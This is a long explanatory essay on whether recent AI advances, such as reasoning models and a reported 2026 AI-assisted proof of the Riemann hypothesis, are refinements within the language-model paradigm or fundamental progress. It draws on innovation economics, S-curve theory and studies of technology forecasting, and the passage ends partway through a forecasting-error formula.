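# Telling refinement within a paradigm from fundamental progress in AI capabilities

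## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since the early 2010s, and the people who study them disagree about what kind of improvement it has been. Some see a single established technique, the large language model, growing bigger and better trained each year. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that predict text. Others see them solving problems that critics said they never would. Economists have long argued over similar questions about older technologies, and their theories and measures apply to AI with some adjustment. Which view is right affects any forecast of when AI will match or exceed human experts.

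Both views appeared in reactions to an announcement in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four separate machine checks of the proof's 175,187 files and reports that all four finished without an error. In a post reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as an alarm signal.

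Two days after the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist gave a much more modest description of modern AI, writing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the field's many methods mostly harness one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already combined the two views in the headline *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). His use of "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021, was ironic.

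Yudkowsky and Pachocki are answering different questions, so they can both be right. Pachocki's remark is about whether the method changed. By method I mean what the economist Giovanni Dosi in 1982 called a technological paradigm, a shared pattern for solving a class of technical problems. An improvement that keeps the basic method is a refinement, however large the gain. Yudkowsky's remark is about whether a core problem was solved, meaning an ability that researchers had already said that current methods lack and general intelligence needs. Solving a core problem is fundamental progress, whether or not the method is new. A refinement can therefore be fundamental progress, and all four combinations of old or new method and solved or unsolved core problem occur.

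| | A core problem fell | No core problem has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| The method changed | Deep learning in the 2010s: networks learned to recognize objects in photographs | World models: systems that learn how a scene responds to actions, still at an early stage |
| The method stayed the same | The Riemann hypothesis, proved with a language model in 2026 | Better training data for language models, 2019 to 2025 |

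Deep learning is the easiest case of fundamental progress to recognize. In the 1970s, AI researchers asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out anything the doctors could not put into words, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts. Deep learning replaced the rules with networks that learn from examples, and those networks picked up some of the unspoken skill.

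World models are a newer departure. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. A robot running one such model from Meta moved objects it had never encountered. But the head of one startup in the field told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly where language models were in 2019, when GPT-2 came out.

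The data example is only refinement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public datasets and published training recipes. Between 2019 and 2025, better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much computation, and better models had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. These gains greatly reduce the computation needed for training, but nobody had named more efficient training as an ability that language models lacked.

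The Riemann entry, where the ability at stake is original mathematics, is the one people dispute. Claude is a language model, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, still describes the company's models as the product of two familiar training stages. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said in March 2026 that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

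The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, thinks people read too much into the result. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge guided the work for months and that it relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but changed little else. He also had not heard of any new technique in the proof. Alpöge's announcement counts against that last point, because in it he credits Claude with a central and unexpected step in the construction. The guidance and the reliance on Lean are stronger objections. They suggest describing the achievement more narrowly, as original mathematics done with an expert steering and a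 computer checking.

Whether AI has solved a core problem can depend on how the problem is worded. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, reports that after the proof, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said superintelligence was arriving, and LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Language models cannot drive, but Waymo's cars use a different kind of AI and have covered more than 200 million miles. The writer of the Transformer article, by comparison, got a license after 50 supervised hours. AI has therefore largely solved the problem "drive a car", though not with language models, while "learn to drive in 50 hours" remains open.

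### How language models are made

A neural network is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the result on. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. Training starts with random weights. The training program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out which way each weight should move to shrink the error, moves them all slightly, and repeats. Deep learning means training a network with many layers in this way.

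The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a network design suited to text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network calculates how relevant each earlier token is to every token, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their relevance. During training, a computer can process all the tokens in a passage at once, which made it practical to train on far more text.

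In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token by assigning a probability to every possible token. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the model's loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over text the model has not seen. Kaplan describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, which is equivalent because good predictions make it possible to store likely text in fewer bits.

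A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. At first people supplied most of the scores, and this training turned text predictors into agreeable chatbots. More recently developers have set tasks in coding and mathematics that a program can check. Training on these tasks produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so spend more computation on hard questions.

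Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, show how much the second stage can add. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data as showing that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

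Does that count as a change of method? Transformer notes that models still get most of their knowledge from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning refines how they reason with it. Learning by trial and error without imitating human data at all would be a much clearer change. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, has founded a company to build systems that learn this way.

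### The scaling law and two other measures

Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computation. In its simplest form the relation, known as a scaling law, is

loss = E + A / C^a

C is the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation because many sentences could reasonably continue in more than one way. A sets the size of the loss above that floor, and the exponent a, a positive number well below 1, sets how fast extra computation reduces it. If a is 0.15, ten times the computation leaves about 71% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about a hundred times the computation.

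The constants in the formula are specific to a particular training recipe. If better data or a better network design makes training k times as efficient, the formula becomes loss = E + A / (kC)^a. Patel and Han's figures of 12.0 and 3.7 are multipliers like k, though Patel and Han compared their models on easy test questions instead of loss because the models had been trained on different datasets. A change of method might alter A and a themselves, and then the old curve would no longer apply.

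A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests how a system copes with unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard setup in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Such a score is evidence about whether a problem was solved, but very little evidence about how. While solving the environments, Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of them, and Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, took this as vindication of his long campaign for symbolic methods. OpenAI may have built something symbolic into the system, or an ordinary language model may have come to take notes that way. Marcus complains that outsiders do not know how Astra works.

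A patent cites earlier patents and publications relevant to the invention, some supplied by the applicant and others added by the patent examiner. Economists treat these citations as a record of which earlier work an invention builds on. If later inventors cite a new device and stop citing the devices that came before it, the new one has probably displaced them. Citations are therefore evidence about whether methods changed, but they don't directly show whether a core problem was solved.

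### The main changes of method

AI has gone through these main changes of method, dated roughly by when each took hold:

- 1950s onward: symbolic programs, in which people write down rules and facts for the computer to apply.
- About 2010 to 2012: deep learning, in which many-layered networks learn from examples.
- 2017: the transformer, on which developers went on to build large language models.
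- 2022: instruction-tuned chatbots, which developers train on human feedback to follow requests.
- 2024: reasoning models, which work at length on a problem before they answer.

An idea can exist for half a century before it becomes dominant. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s, but by 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules.

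Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* has a similar list, without the symbolic programs, and treats it as a family tree. Any proposed successor can then be compared with present language models by how far back they share an ancestor. LeCun's preferred systems would keep deep learning and drop the language model, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. On this view, being a "new paradigm" is a matter of degree, and replacing the transformer would be a much smaller change than replacing neural networks.

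### Why a forecaster needs the answer

A forecaster who thinks present methods are enough can extend a curve of loss or benchmark scores, estimate how fast computation and efficiency will grow, and read off a date. But the slope can change without warning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The forecaster also has to translate loss into abilities. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

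A forecaster who thinks something is missing has no such curve to extend. LeCun holds this view. In a debate reported by The Decoder, he called language models a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence because of how they make predictions, while the DeepMind researcher Adam Brown defended them. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still needed at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. If those odds are right, half the probability in a forecast depends on when someone makes an invention that doesn't exist yet. The forecaster can't estimate that date from progress with existing technology. They have to use other evidence, such as how often comparable inventions arrived in the past, and then allow time for developers to scale up the new method. Astral Codex Ten objects to people who skip this step and assume that AI must be far away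 because it needs a new paradigm.

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis show how far off a predicted date can be. According to Williams, Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A week before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was about 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there do not keep their forecasts current. A predicted date can also be too early. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, in which case someone who extrapolated from progress in mathematics to everything else would expect human-level AI much too soon.

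## The theory of technological paradigms

Economists who study innovation use "paradigm" to mean the ideas engineers in a field share about which problems matter, which scientific principles to apply and what counts as an improvement. Giovanni Dosi introduced the idea in response to a dispute about what directs invention. On the demand-pull view, customers' wants direct it, and inventors choose suitable techniques from those available. On the technology-push view, science produces new techniques and the economy absorbs them. Dosi's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) argued that neither force alone explains why engineers follow a few directions for decades and ignore the rest.

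### Dosi's argument

Dosi borrowed from two writers on science, the historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Kuhn argued in 1962 that researchers in a mature field mostly do "normal science". They take some past achievement as a model, solve puzzles that resemble it and rarely question its assumptions. When enough results don't fit, the field enters a crisis, and a new paradigm replaces the old one. Lakatos wrote instead about research programs. Members of a program follow a negative heuristic, which is a rule to protect its core assumptions from criticism, and a positive heuristic, which is a set of hints about what to work on next.

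Dosi defined a technological paradigm as a "model" and a "pattern" for solving selected technological problems, using selected scientific principles and materials technologies. Engineers who share a paradigm start from the same description of their task. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) describes the task in microelectronics as making circuits smaller, which leads engineers to look for equipment that can draw finer patterns on silicon.

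The shared description also limits which possibilities engineers consider. García Farjat's *Sobre los paradigmas tecnológicos de G. Dosi* quotes Dosi describing engineers and their organizations as "blind", so to speak, to possibilities outside the paradigm. For example, an engineer whose job is to make vacuum tubes run cooler has little reason to study crystals.

Because many engineers push on the same few properties, progress follows a fairly regular path, called the trajectory. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, describe learning along this path as local and cumulative, meaning that new techniques resemble the ones in use and each solution builds on earlier ones. Solutions also create new problems. For example, a faster machine tool needs a different cutting material, which forces changes elsewhere in the machine.

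The theory predicts that the direction of progress will stay much the same when the prices of labor or materials change, but will change abruptly when the underlying knowledge changes. Dosi and Nelson report that researchers have found regular paths almost wherever they have plotted the data. Civilian and military aircraft, for example, followed separate paths, each with steady improvement in the trade-offs among power, weight, speed and range.

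Costs often fall along a trajectory according to a simple formula, the learning curve:

p = αX^β

Here p is the cost of one unit, X is the total number of units produced so far, and α and β are constants for the particular technology. β is negative when costs fall. If each doubling of X cuts the cost by 20%, β is about −0.32. The scaling law for language models has a similar form, with computation in place of accumulated output and a floor added. Dosi's theory would therefore lead one to expect a regular fall in loss from a technology on a trajectory. But Dosi and Nelson warn that engineers who extrapolate such curves get a useful picture of where the technology is going but still misjudge the time and cost of getting there.

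According to Dosi, a new paradigm can emerge when science opens a new opportunity or when engineers find it increasingly hard to make progress in the old direction. Several candidates then compete. Companies ask whether each one is feasible, can be sold and will make a profit, and public agencies or demanding early customers can influence the choice. Dosi had no mathematical model that could predict the winner, as the STEPS Centre notes in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, its summary of his article.

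Dosi and Nelson call all progress along a trajectory "normal", however big or fast, and reserve "radical" for innovations that come with a change of paradigm. On this definition, the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 is not in itself a sign of a new paradigm. A change in what engineers measure would be a better sign. Engineers working on vacuum tubes paid attention to heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. When solid-state components such as transistors arrived, heat loss became less important and miniaturization much more important.

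### Designs, skills and connections

In a 1978 article on patterns of industrial innovation, William Abernathy and James Utterback looked at how an industry changes as its product matures. In the four years before the Model T, Ford sold cars with five engines, with two to six cylinders, and built them in a factory that worked much like a job shop. The Model T was an early example of what they called a dominant design, a combination of features that customers come to expect and competitors have to match. Once an industry has a dominant design, companies put less effort into rethinking the product and more into making it cheaply.

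*Interaction of design hierarchies* (Clark, 1985) describes this as a shift from a "fluid" stage, with varied designs and erratic production, to a "specific" stage, with standard designs and high volumes. A settled design makes regular improvement possible, but that improvement also tends to lock the design in. AcaWiki's *Innovation* attributes the point about lock-in to a 1985 paper by Abernathy and Clark.

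A paradigm can exist without a dominant design. Dosi and Nelson's example is pharmaceuticals, where chemists share methods of searching for drugs but two drugs for the same disease may have quite different structures. So a change of design and a change of paradigm are separate events, although they often happen together.

In a 1986 paper, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson examined how breakthroughs affected existing skills in the American cement, airline and minicomputer industries, from each industry's beginnings to 1980. They called the rotary kiln, introduced to cement making in the 1890s, competence-destroying because experience with the older upright kilns was of little use in running it. Later, longer rotary kilns were competence-enhancing because people could apply what they already knew about rotary kilns. Competence-destroying breakthroughs tended to come from new firms, while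 established firms tended to introduce the competence-enhancing ones.

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark pointed out in 1990 that a product consists of parts and connections between them, and that an innovation can change either. This gives four types of innovation, three of which they illustrated with the ceiling fan and one with the telephone.

| | Connections between parts stay the same | Connections between parts change |
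|---|---|---|
| Ideas behind the parts stay the same | Incremental: better blades or a stronger motor for a ceiling fan | Architectural: a portable fan |
| Ideas behind the parts change | Modular: a digital telephone dial in place of an analog one | Radical: central air conditioning |

Their main evidence came from the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Kasper Instruments was a leader in contact aligners, in which a patterned mask touches the wafer. A proximity aligner has nearly the same parts but holds the mask a tiny distance from the wafer, and the mechanism that sets this gap affects the rest of the machine in new ways. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's successful proximity aligner and dismissed it as a copy of their own machine. They knew the parts well but missed the new connections between them, and Kasper lost its lead. A change that barely alters a product's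 components can still displace an established company.

### Four tests

This work suggests four questions about a suspected change of paradigm. Do old skills and equipment keep their value? Do engineers still use the same measures of success? Do the same firms still lead? Does the basic design survive? Each "no" strengthens the case for a new paradigm.

In *An emerging paradigm or just another trajectory?*, Martinelli applied tests of this kind to telephone switches, the equipment that connects one caller to another. Martinelli asked which skills each generation required, what obstacles engineers saw and how they tried to remove them. Martinelli found only four paradigms among the seven generations described in the technical literature: manual switchboards, electromechanical switches, electronic circuit switching and packet switching.

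Electronic switches made mechanical skills obsolete, though some maintenance workers kept greasing the components as if they were still mechanical. The later digital switches required Boolean algebra and more advanced programming, but Martinelli places them in the electronic paradigm and says the change to decentralized control deepened existing skills. Packet switching broke with this paradigm. It came from the computer industry and did away with the reserved line that telephone engineers had taken for granted. Equipment cut each message into packets and sent them separately, so engineers could no longer guarantee the quality of a call.

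In AI, the transitions from recurrent networks to transformers and from pretrained chatbots to reasoning models are harder to classify. The table also includes the earlier move from hand-written rules to networks that learn from examples, to check that the tests can detect a change of paradigm.

| Test | Hand-written rules to learned networks | Recurrent networks to transformers | Pretrained chatbots to reasoning models |
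|---|---|---|---|
| Do old skills and equipment keep their value? | Mostly no | Mostly yes | Yes |
| Are the measures of success the same? | No | Yes | No |
| Do the same firms lead? | No | Partly | Mostly yes |
| Does the basic design survive? | No | No | Yes |

The comparison case fails every test. People skilled at interviewing experts and writing rules found little use for those skills in training networks. In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026), an economist in Dosi's tradition, describes how researchers moved from refining representations of knowledge to improving measured performance on data, and how a fragmented and largely academic field became a concentrated industry.

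A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates after each token. It can't process the hundredth token until it has finished the ninety-ninth, and information from early tokens tends to fade. In 2014, researchers working on machine translation added attention, which lets the network look back at all the words of the sentence being translated and weight them by relevance. The transformer dropped the running summary and kept attention.

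Most of what engineers knew survived the change from recurrent networks to the transformer. They still trained many-layered networks in the same way and still used graphics chips, which became more valuable because the transformer made better use of them. Knowing how to make a network keep a good running summary became much less valuable. The measures of success stayed the same. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, reported its translation quality with the standard score already used for recurrent networks.

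The test about firms gives mixed results. Google was already running a translation service on recurrent networks when its researchers introduced the transformer. This fits Tushman and Anderson's pattern for a competence-enhancing change. But OpenAI, a much younger organization, took the lead in large language models with GPT-3 in 2020. A newcomer's success is weaker evidence of a new paradigm when the established firm invented the technology and could have used it the same way.

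Developers make reasoning models by training the same transformer further, so the design survives and nearly all the equipment and skills of the earlier stage keep their value. OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT in 2022, released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and Google and Anthropic soon followed. The main surprise was DeepSeek, a young Chinese company whose R1 model came close to o1's performance in January 2025.

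The measures of success did change. Researchers could no longer rank the models by pretraining loss, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published charts of accuracy against the computation the model used while answering, a quantity that had received much less attention with earlier chatbots. This resembles the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, when miniaturization became far more important. One difference is that developers kept the old measure for the first stage of training and added the new one for the second.

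The two transitions therefore fail different tests. The transformer is best described as a new dominant design within deep learning, and reasoning models as a new trajectory that uses the same design. Neither was as large a change as the move from rules to learned networks, though lists of AI's changes of method usually include both. Martinelli's digital switches closely parallel reasoning models, since they too required new skills and raised new problems without making the old expertise worthless.

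For a forecaster, the test about measures has the most immediate consequences, because a refinement can make an old curve a poor predictor. Someone who in 2023 correctly predicted that the transformer would survive, but estimated future abilities by extending the pretraining loss curve, would have missed most of what reasoning models added.

### How evolutionary economists describe current AI

Economists in Dosi's tradition call themselves evolutionary because they think technology advances by trial, error and selection. Moggi's paper is among their most recent on AI, and Dosi reviewed it. Moggi treats current AI as a trajectory whose guiding rule is scaling. Developers use larger models, more data and more computation, and each success gives them reason to invest in the next increase. Large language models extend deep learning and, Moggi writes, "do not introduce a fundamentally new learning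 paradigm". The new elements are the scale, the infrastructure and the concentration of the industry in a few companies.

The four tests support most of this. The transformer and the reasoning model both still learn from examples by adjusting weights. Moggi's further claim, that gains often come from scaling instead of conceptual breakthroughs, fits the years up to GPT-4 better than the years since, when much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A defender of Moggi could answer that developers scale reinforcement learning too, so the guiding rule still holds, only at a different stage of training. That answer is reasonable, but it broadens "scaling" to include almost any technique that benefits from more computation. Moggi's table of the phases of AI has no separate row for reasoning models between foundation models and agents.

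*The development of AI and its impact on business models* (Fanti, Guarascio and Moggi, 2020), also written in this tradition, describes AI as the combination of three trajectories: better algorithms, more data from the internet, and cheaper computing power and storage. It leaves open whether AI will begin a new era in the economy or belongs to the late phase of the computer revolution. It also reports the view of two other economists, Cetrulo and Nuvolari, that recent AI is an incremental development within that revolution.

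Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021), in *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects*, see a "potential for paradigmatic change" in AI because it is starting to look like a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. This is a claim about AI's effects on the economy. It is compatible with Moggi's claim that the method has not changed, because an old method can transform new industries once it becomes good enough.

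### Objections to the theory

Critics say that people recognize paradigms only afterwards. Iori and colleagues, summarizing Dosi, describe trajectories as visible in retrospect, after scattered research has converged on particular ways of solving problems. That can take decades. Engineers began developing one kind of digital telephone switch in the mid-1930s, about 40 years before anyone sold it, and an observer in 1940 could not have known that it would matter.

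The best reply is that the objection confuses whether a method is different with whether it will succeed. Martinelli's criteria address only whether it is different. Engineers know at the time which skills they need and which obstacles they face, and patents record both. The same is true in AI today. We can see that a world model needs measures of success other than next-token loss without knowing whether such models will replace language models.

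Martinelli's claim that a change of paradigm destroys competence "almost by definition" weakens the reply. If the claim is right, lost skills help to identify a new paradigm, but a study can't then present that loss as a discovery about the effects of new paradigms. Martinelli also had the advantage of hindsight.

A more serious objection is that whether an advance counts as refinement or fundamental progress depends on the level of description. Dosi and Nelson apply "paradigm" to single technologies, such as semiconductors or the internal combustion engine. Perez (2009) uses "techno-economic paradigm" much more broadly, for a set of practices that spreads from a technological revolution to the whole economy. The level easily shifts even within Moggi's paper, which treats AI in different places as a paradigm built around scaling, as a trajectory, and as a "regime" inside a semiconductor paradigm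 that has lasted since the 1970s.

Henderson and Clark's types have the same difficulty, because the transformer can accurately be called modular, architectural or radical, depending on how one defines the product and its central idea. If the product is the whole system for training a model, the transformer was a modular innovation, because it replaced the network and left the other parts alone. If the product is the network itself, the transformer was closer to an architectural innovation, because it rearranged familiar parts such as attention and ordinary layers. Someone who regards the running summary as the central idea of a language network could even call the transformer radical.

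The usual reply is to fix the level before applying the tests, and to choose it according to the purpose. A chip maker deciding what to build needs to know whether neural networks will survive, and cares less about whether transformers will. A forecaster who wants to extend a curve should choose the level at which the curve's constants have held steady. *Technological paradigms and complex technical systems*, an article about smart homes, recovers a distinction of Kuhn's that also offers some help: a paradigm can be an example that others imitate or a commitment that a group shares. In 2017 the example changed from recurrent networks to the transformer, while the commitment to learning from large amounts of data with large amounts of computation grew stronger.

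García Farjat objects that Dosi carried over too much of Kuhn's picture of one paradigm replacing another. Technologies commonly exist side by side, and engineers keep much of what they learned under an older approach. Martinelli's history supports this, since her paradigms often overlapped and telephone companies used switches of different ages in the same network. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also supports it, since it combined a language model with Lean, a program that applies explicit logical rules in the style of the older symbolic tradition. Under a theory that allows for coexistence, LeCun's or Marcus's preferred methods could contribute as components alongside language models without first replacing them.

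García Farjat also finds that Dosi says too little about why a paradigm breaks down. In Kuhn's account, researchers accumulate failures they can't explain, and these produce a crisis. Dosi mentions exhausted opportunities but doesn't describe a comparable process in detail, so the theory gives no way to calculate when a new paradigm will arrive.

In AI, the abilities that critics say language models lack could be the equivalent of Kuhn's unexplained failures. Developers have little reason to look for alternatives if refinements keep supplying those abilities, but the search becomes easier to justify if the same failures persist while spending on computation grows. A new method could still emerge without such a crisis, because Dosi's other trigger, a scientific advance that makes a better method possible, does not depend on the old method ceasing to improve.

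## S-curves and the record of past technologies

Dosi's theory doesn't predict when a paradigm will run out of room for improvement. Many people try to predict this by plotting performance over time and looking for an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off near a limit. The common objection to extrapolating AI progress, that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, is true but only helps a forecaster who can tell how close the limit is.

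There are good reasons to expect an S-curve. A new technology often improves slowly at first, because few people work on it and they don't yet know which problems matter. Early successes bring in money and engineers, and progress speeds up. Eventually progress slows as the technology approaches a limit, which may come from physics or from the design. A propeller, for example, loses efficiency when its tips approach the speed of sound, and a sailing ship with too many masts is more than its crew can handle.

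The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here y is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and m is the midpoint, when performance reaches half the ceiling. The formula follows from assuming that performance grows by r × y × (1 − y/L) per unit of time. While y is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches L, that factor approaches zero, and so does growth. The midpoint is also the inflection point, where growth starts to slow.

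This assumption describes how an epidemic spreads, because each case infects others until few people are left to infect. It is only an analogy for a technology, which may not have one fixed ceiling or a curve whose second half mirrors the first.

### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

Suppose a technology follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100. The table compares this curve with the exponential it closely follows at first. One doubling is the time the exponential takes to double.

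| Time | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings before the midpoint | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 4 before | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6% |
| 3 before | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 2 before | 25 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 before | 50 | 33 | 33% |
| Midpoint | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 after | 200 | 67 | 67% |

The gap between the two curves is 1/(1 + 2^k) at k doublings before the midpoint. If measurements are off by 10 or 20%, they look the same until the technology is quite close to its midpoint.

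A real forecaster is worse off than the table suggests, because they don't know the original exponential and have to fit one to the data. An exponential with a doubling time about 10% longer than the original passes within about 4% of all four logistic values from five to two doublings before the midpoint. But one doubling after the midpoint, it gives 132 when the true value is 67.

The height of the ceiling is just as hard to estimate. Two logistic curves can begin as the same exponential even if one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. When that exponential reaches 12.5, the curves are at 11.1 and 12.3. A measurement error of about 10% can therefore hide a tenfold difference in the technology's ceiling.

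Percentage growth falls from the start of a logistic curve, so a forecaster could look for that decline instead. Two doublings before the midpoint, the rate is still 80% of its initial value. But a growth rate is calculated from the difference between two measurements, and noise in either can hide a change of that size.

### Foster's advice and Christensen's disk drives

In his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, Richard Foster, a director at the consulting firm McKinsey, drew S-curves with effort instead of time on the horizontal axis, so that they showed how much improvement each further dollar of research bought. He argued that a company that understood the physics of its product could work out the product's limit and see how much room remained, without having to rely on fitting a curve. If little room remained, the company should move to a technology with a higher limit,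 even one that performed worse at first.

One of Foster's examples is the Thomas W. Lawson, a seven-masted schooner that entered service in 1902 to compete with steamships. It was hard to maneuver and sank off the Isles of Scilly in 1907. Another example is tire cord, where DuPont kept investing in nylon while Celanese won the market with polyester, which had more room to improve.

Clayton Christensen, then a researcher at Harvard Business School, examined this advice in two 1992 articles on the disk drive industry. The first covered components such as the head, which reads and writes data on a spinning magnetic disk. Component performance did follow S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. IBM moved early from ferrite heads to thin-film heads, which are made with methods similar to those used for computer chips. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept refining ferrite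 heads and achieved far better performance with them than IBM had.

Christensen concluded that a forecast can cause a technology's curve to flatten. If engineers believe that the technology is nearly exhausted, they stop working on it, and it stops improving. This weakens Foster's case, since the companies in the study had access to much the same physics and still disagreed about the limit. It also means that if AI developers moved their money from language models to world models, a later plateau in language models would be weak evidence of what language models could have done.

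The second article, Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), showed that new firms had an advantage in new arrangements of the parts but not in new components. In the early 1980s, a new 5.25-inch drive held about 10 megabytes, while the 8-inch drives in minicomputers held about 60. Makers of desktop computers bought the smaller drives anyway because they were compact and cheap, and the drives improved until minicomputer makers wanted them too. A graph of a single performance measure hides this kind of change because the new technology first succeeds on a different measure.

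Determining whether S-curves are typical requires evidence from more than one industry. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis collected data on 14 technologies in four markets, including computer monitors and desktop printers, for their 2005 article "Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation". The results contradicted the idea of a single S-curve. Performance usually stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, often more than once. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed several times and sometimes never, whereas in the textbook picture the new technology overtakes the old one exactly once.

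A manager who mistook the first plateau for a technology's limit would often have abandoned it just before it improved. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) introduced a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which predicts how large the next jump will be and how long it will take to arrive. Step And Wait gave better forecasts than the eight traditional models it was compared with, including Moore's law and the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve.

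Some of the flatness probably comes from how people measure technology. The best product on sale improves only when a company releases a new one, even if work in the laboratory is steady. AI benchmark records likewise move when a developer releases a model.

### How well simple trends predict costs

If S-curves are hard to use, a forecaster might instead assume that the present trend will continue. Two large studies tested how well this would have worked in the past. Both used hindcasting, in which researchers make a forecast using only the data available at a past date, then compare it with what happened.

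*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws against cost and production data for 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. Wright's law, the learning curve described earlier, relates cost to the total number of units produced. Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A more complicated law that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

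The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls 10% a year while total production grows 30% a year, then cost falls 24% with each doubling of total production, and both laws describe the same data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond et al., 2017) found that the two laws' forecasts also tend to err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

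Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions only when production stops growing at its usual rate. If growth slows, Wright's law predicts slower progress, while Moore's law predicts no change. A similar ambiguity arises in AI because developers have rapidly increased their use of computation for years. A steady trend over time can't show how much progress would continue if spending leveled off.

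Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + this year's shock

A shock here is any departure from the average, such as a shortage of materials. In this model the technology doesn't return to its old trend line after a bad year. It continues from wherever it is, so shocks accumulate and forecasts get worse with distance. If the forecaster has n past yearly changes to work from and looks h years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, is

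(n − 1)/(n − 3) × (h + h²/n)
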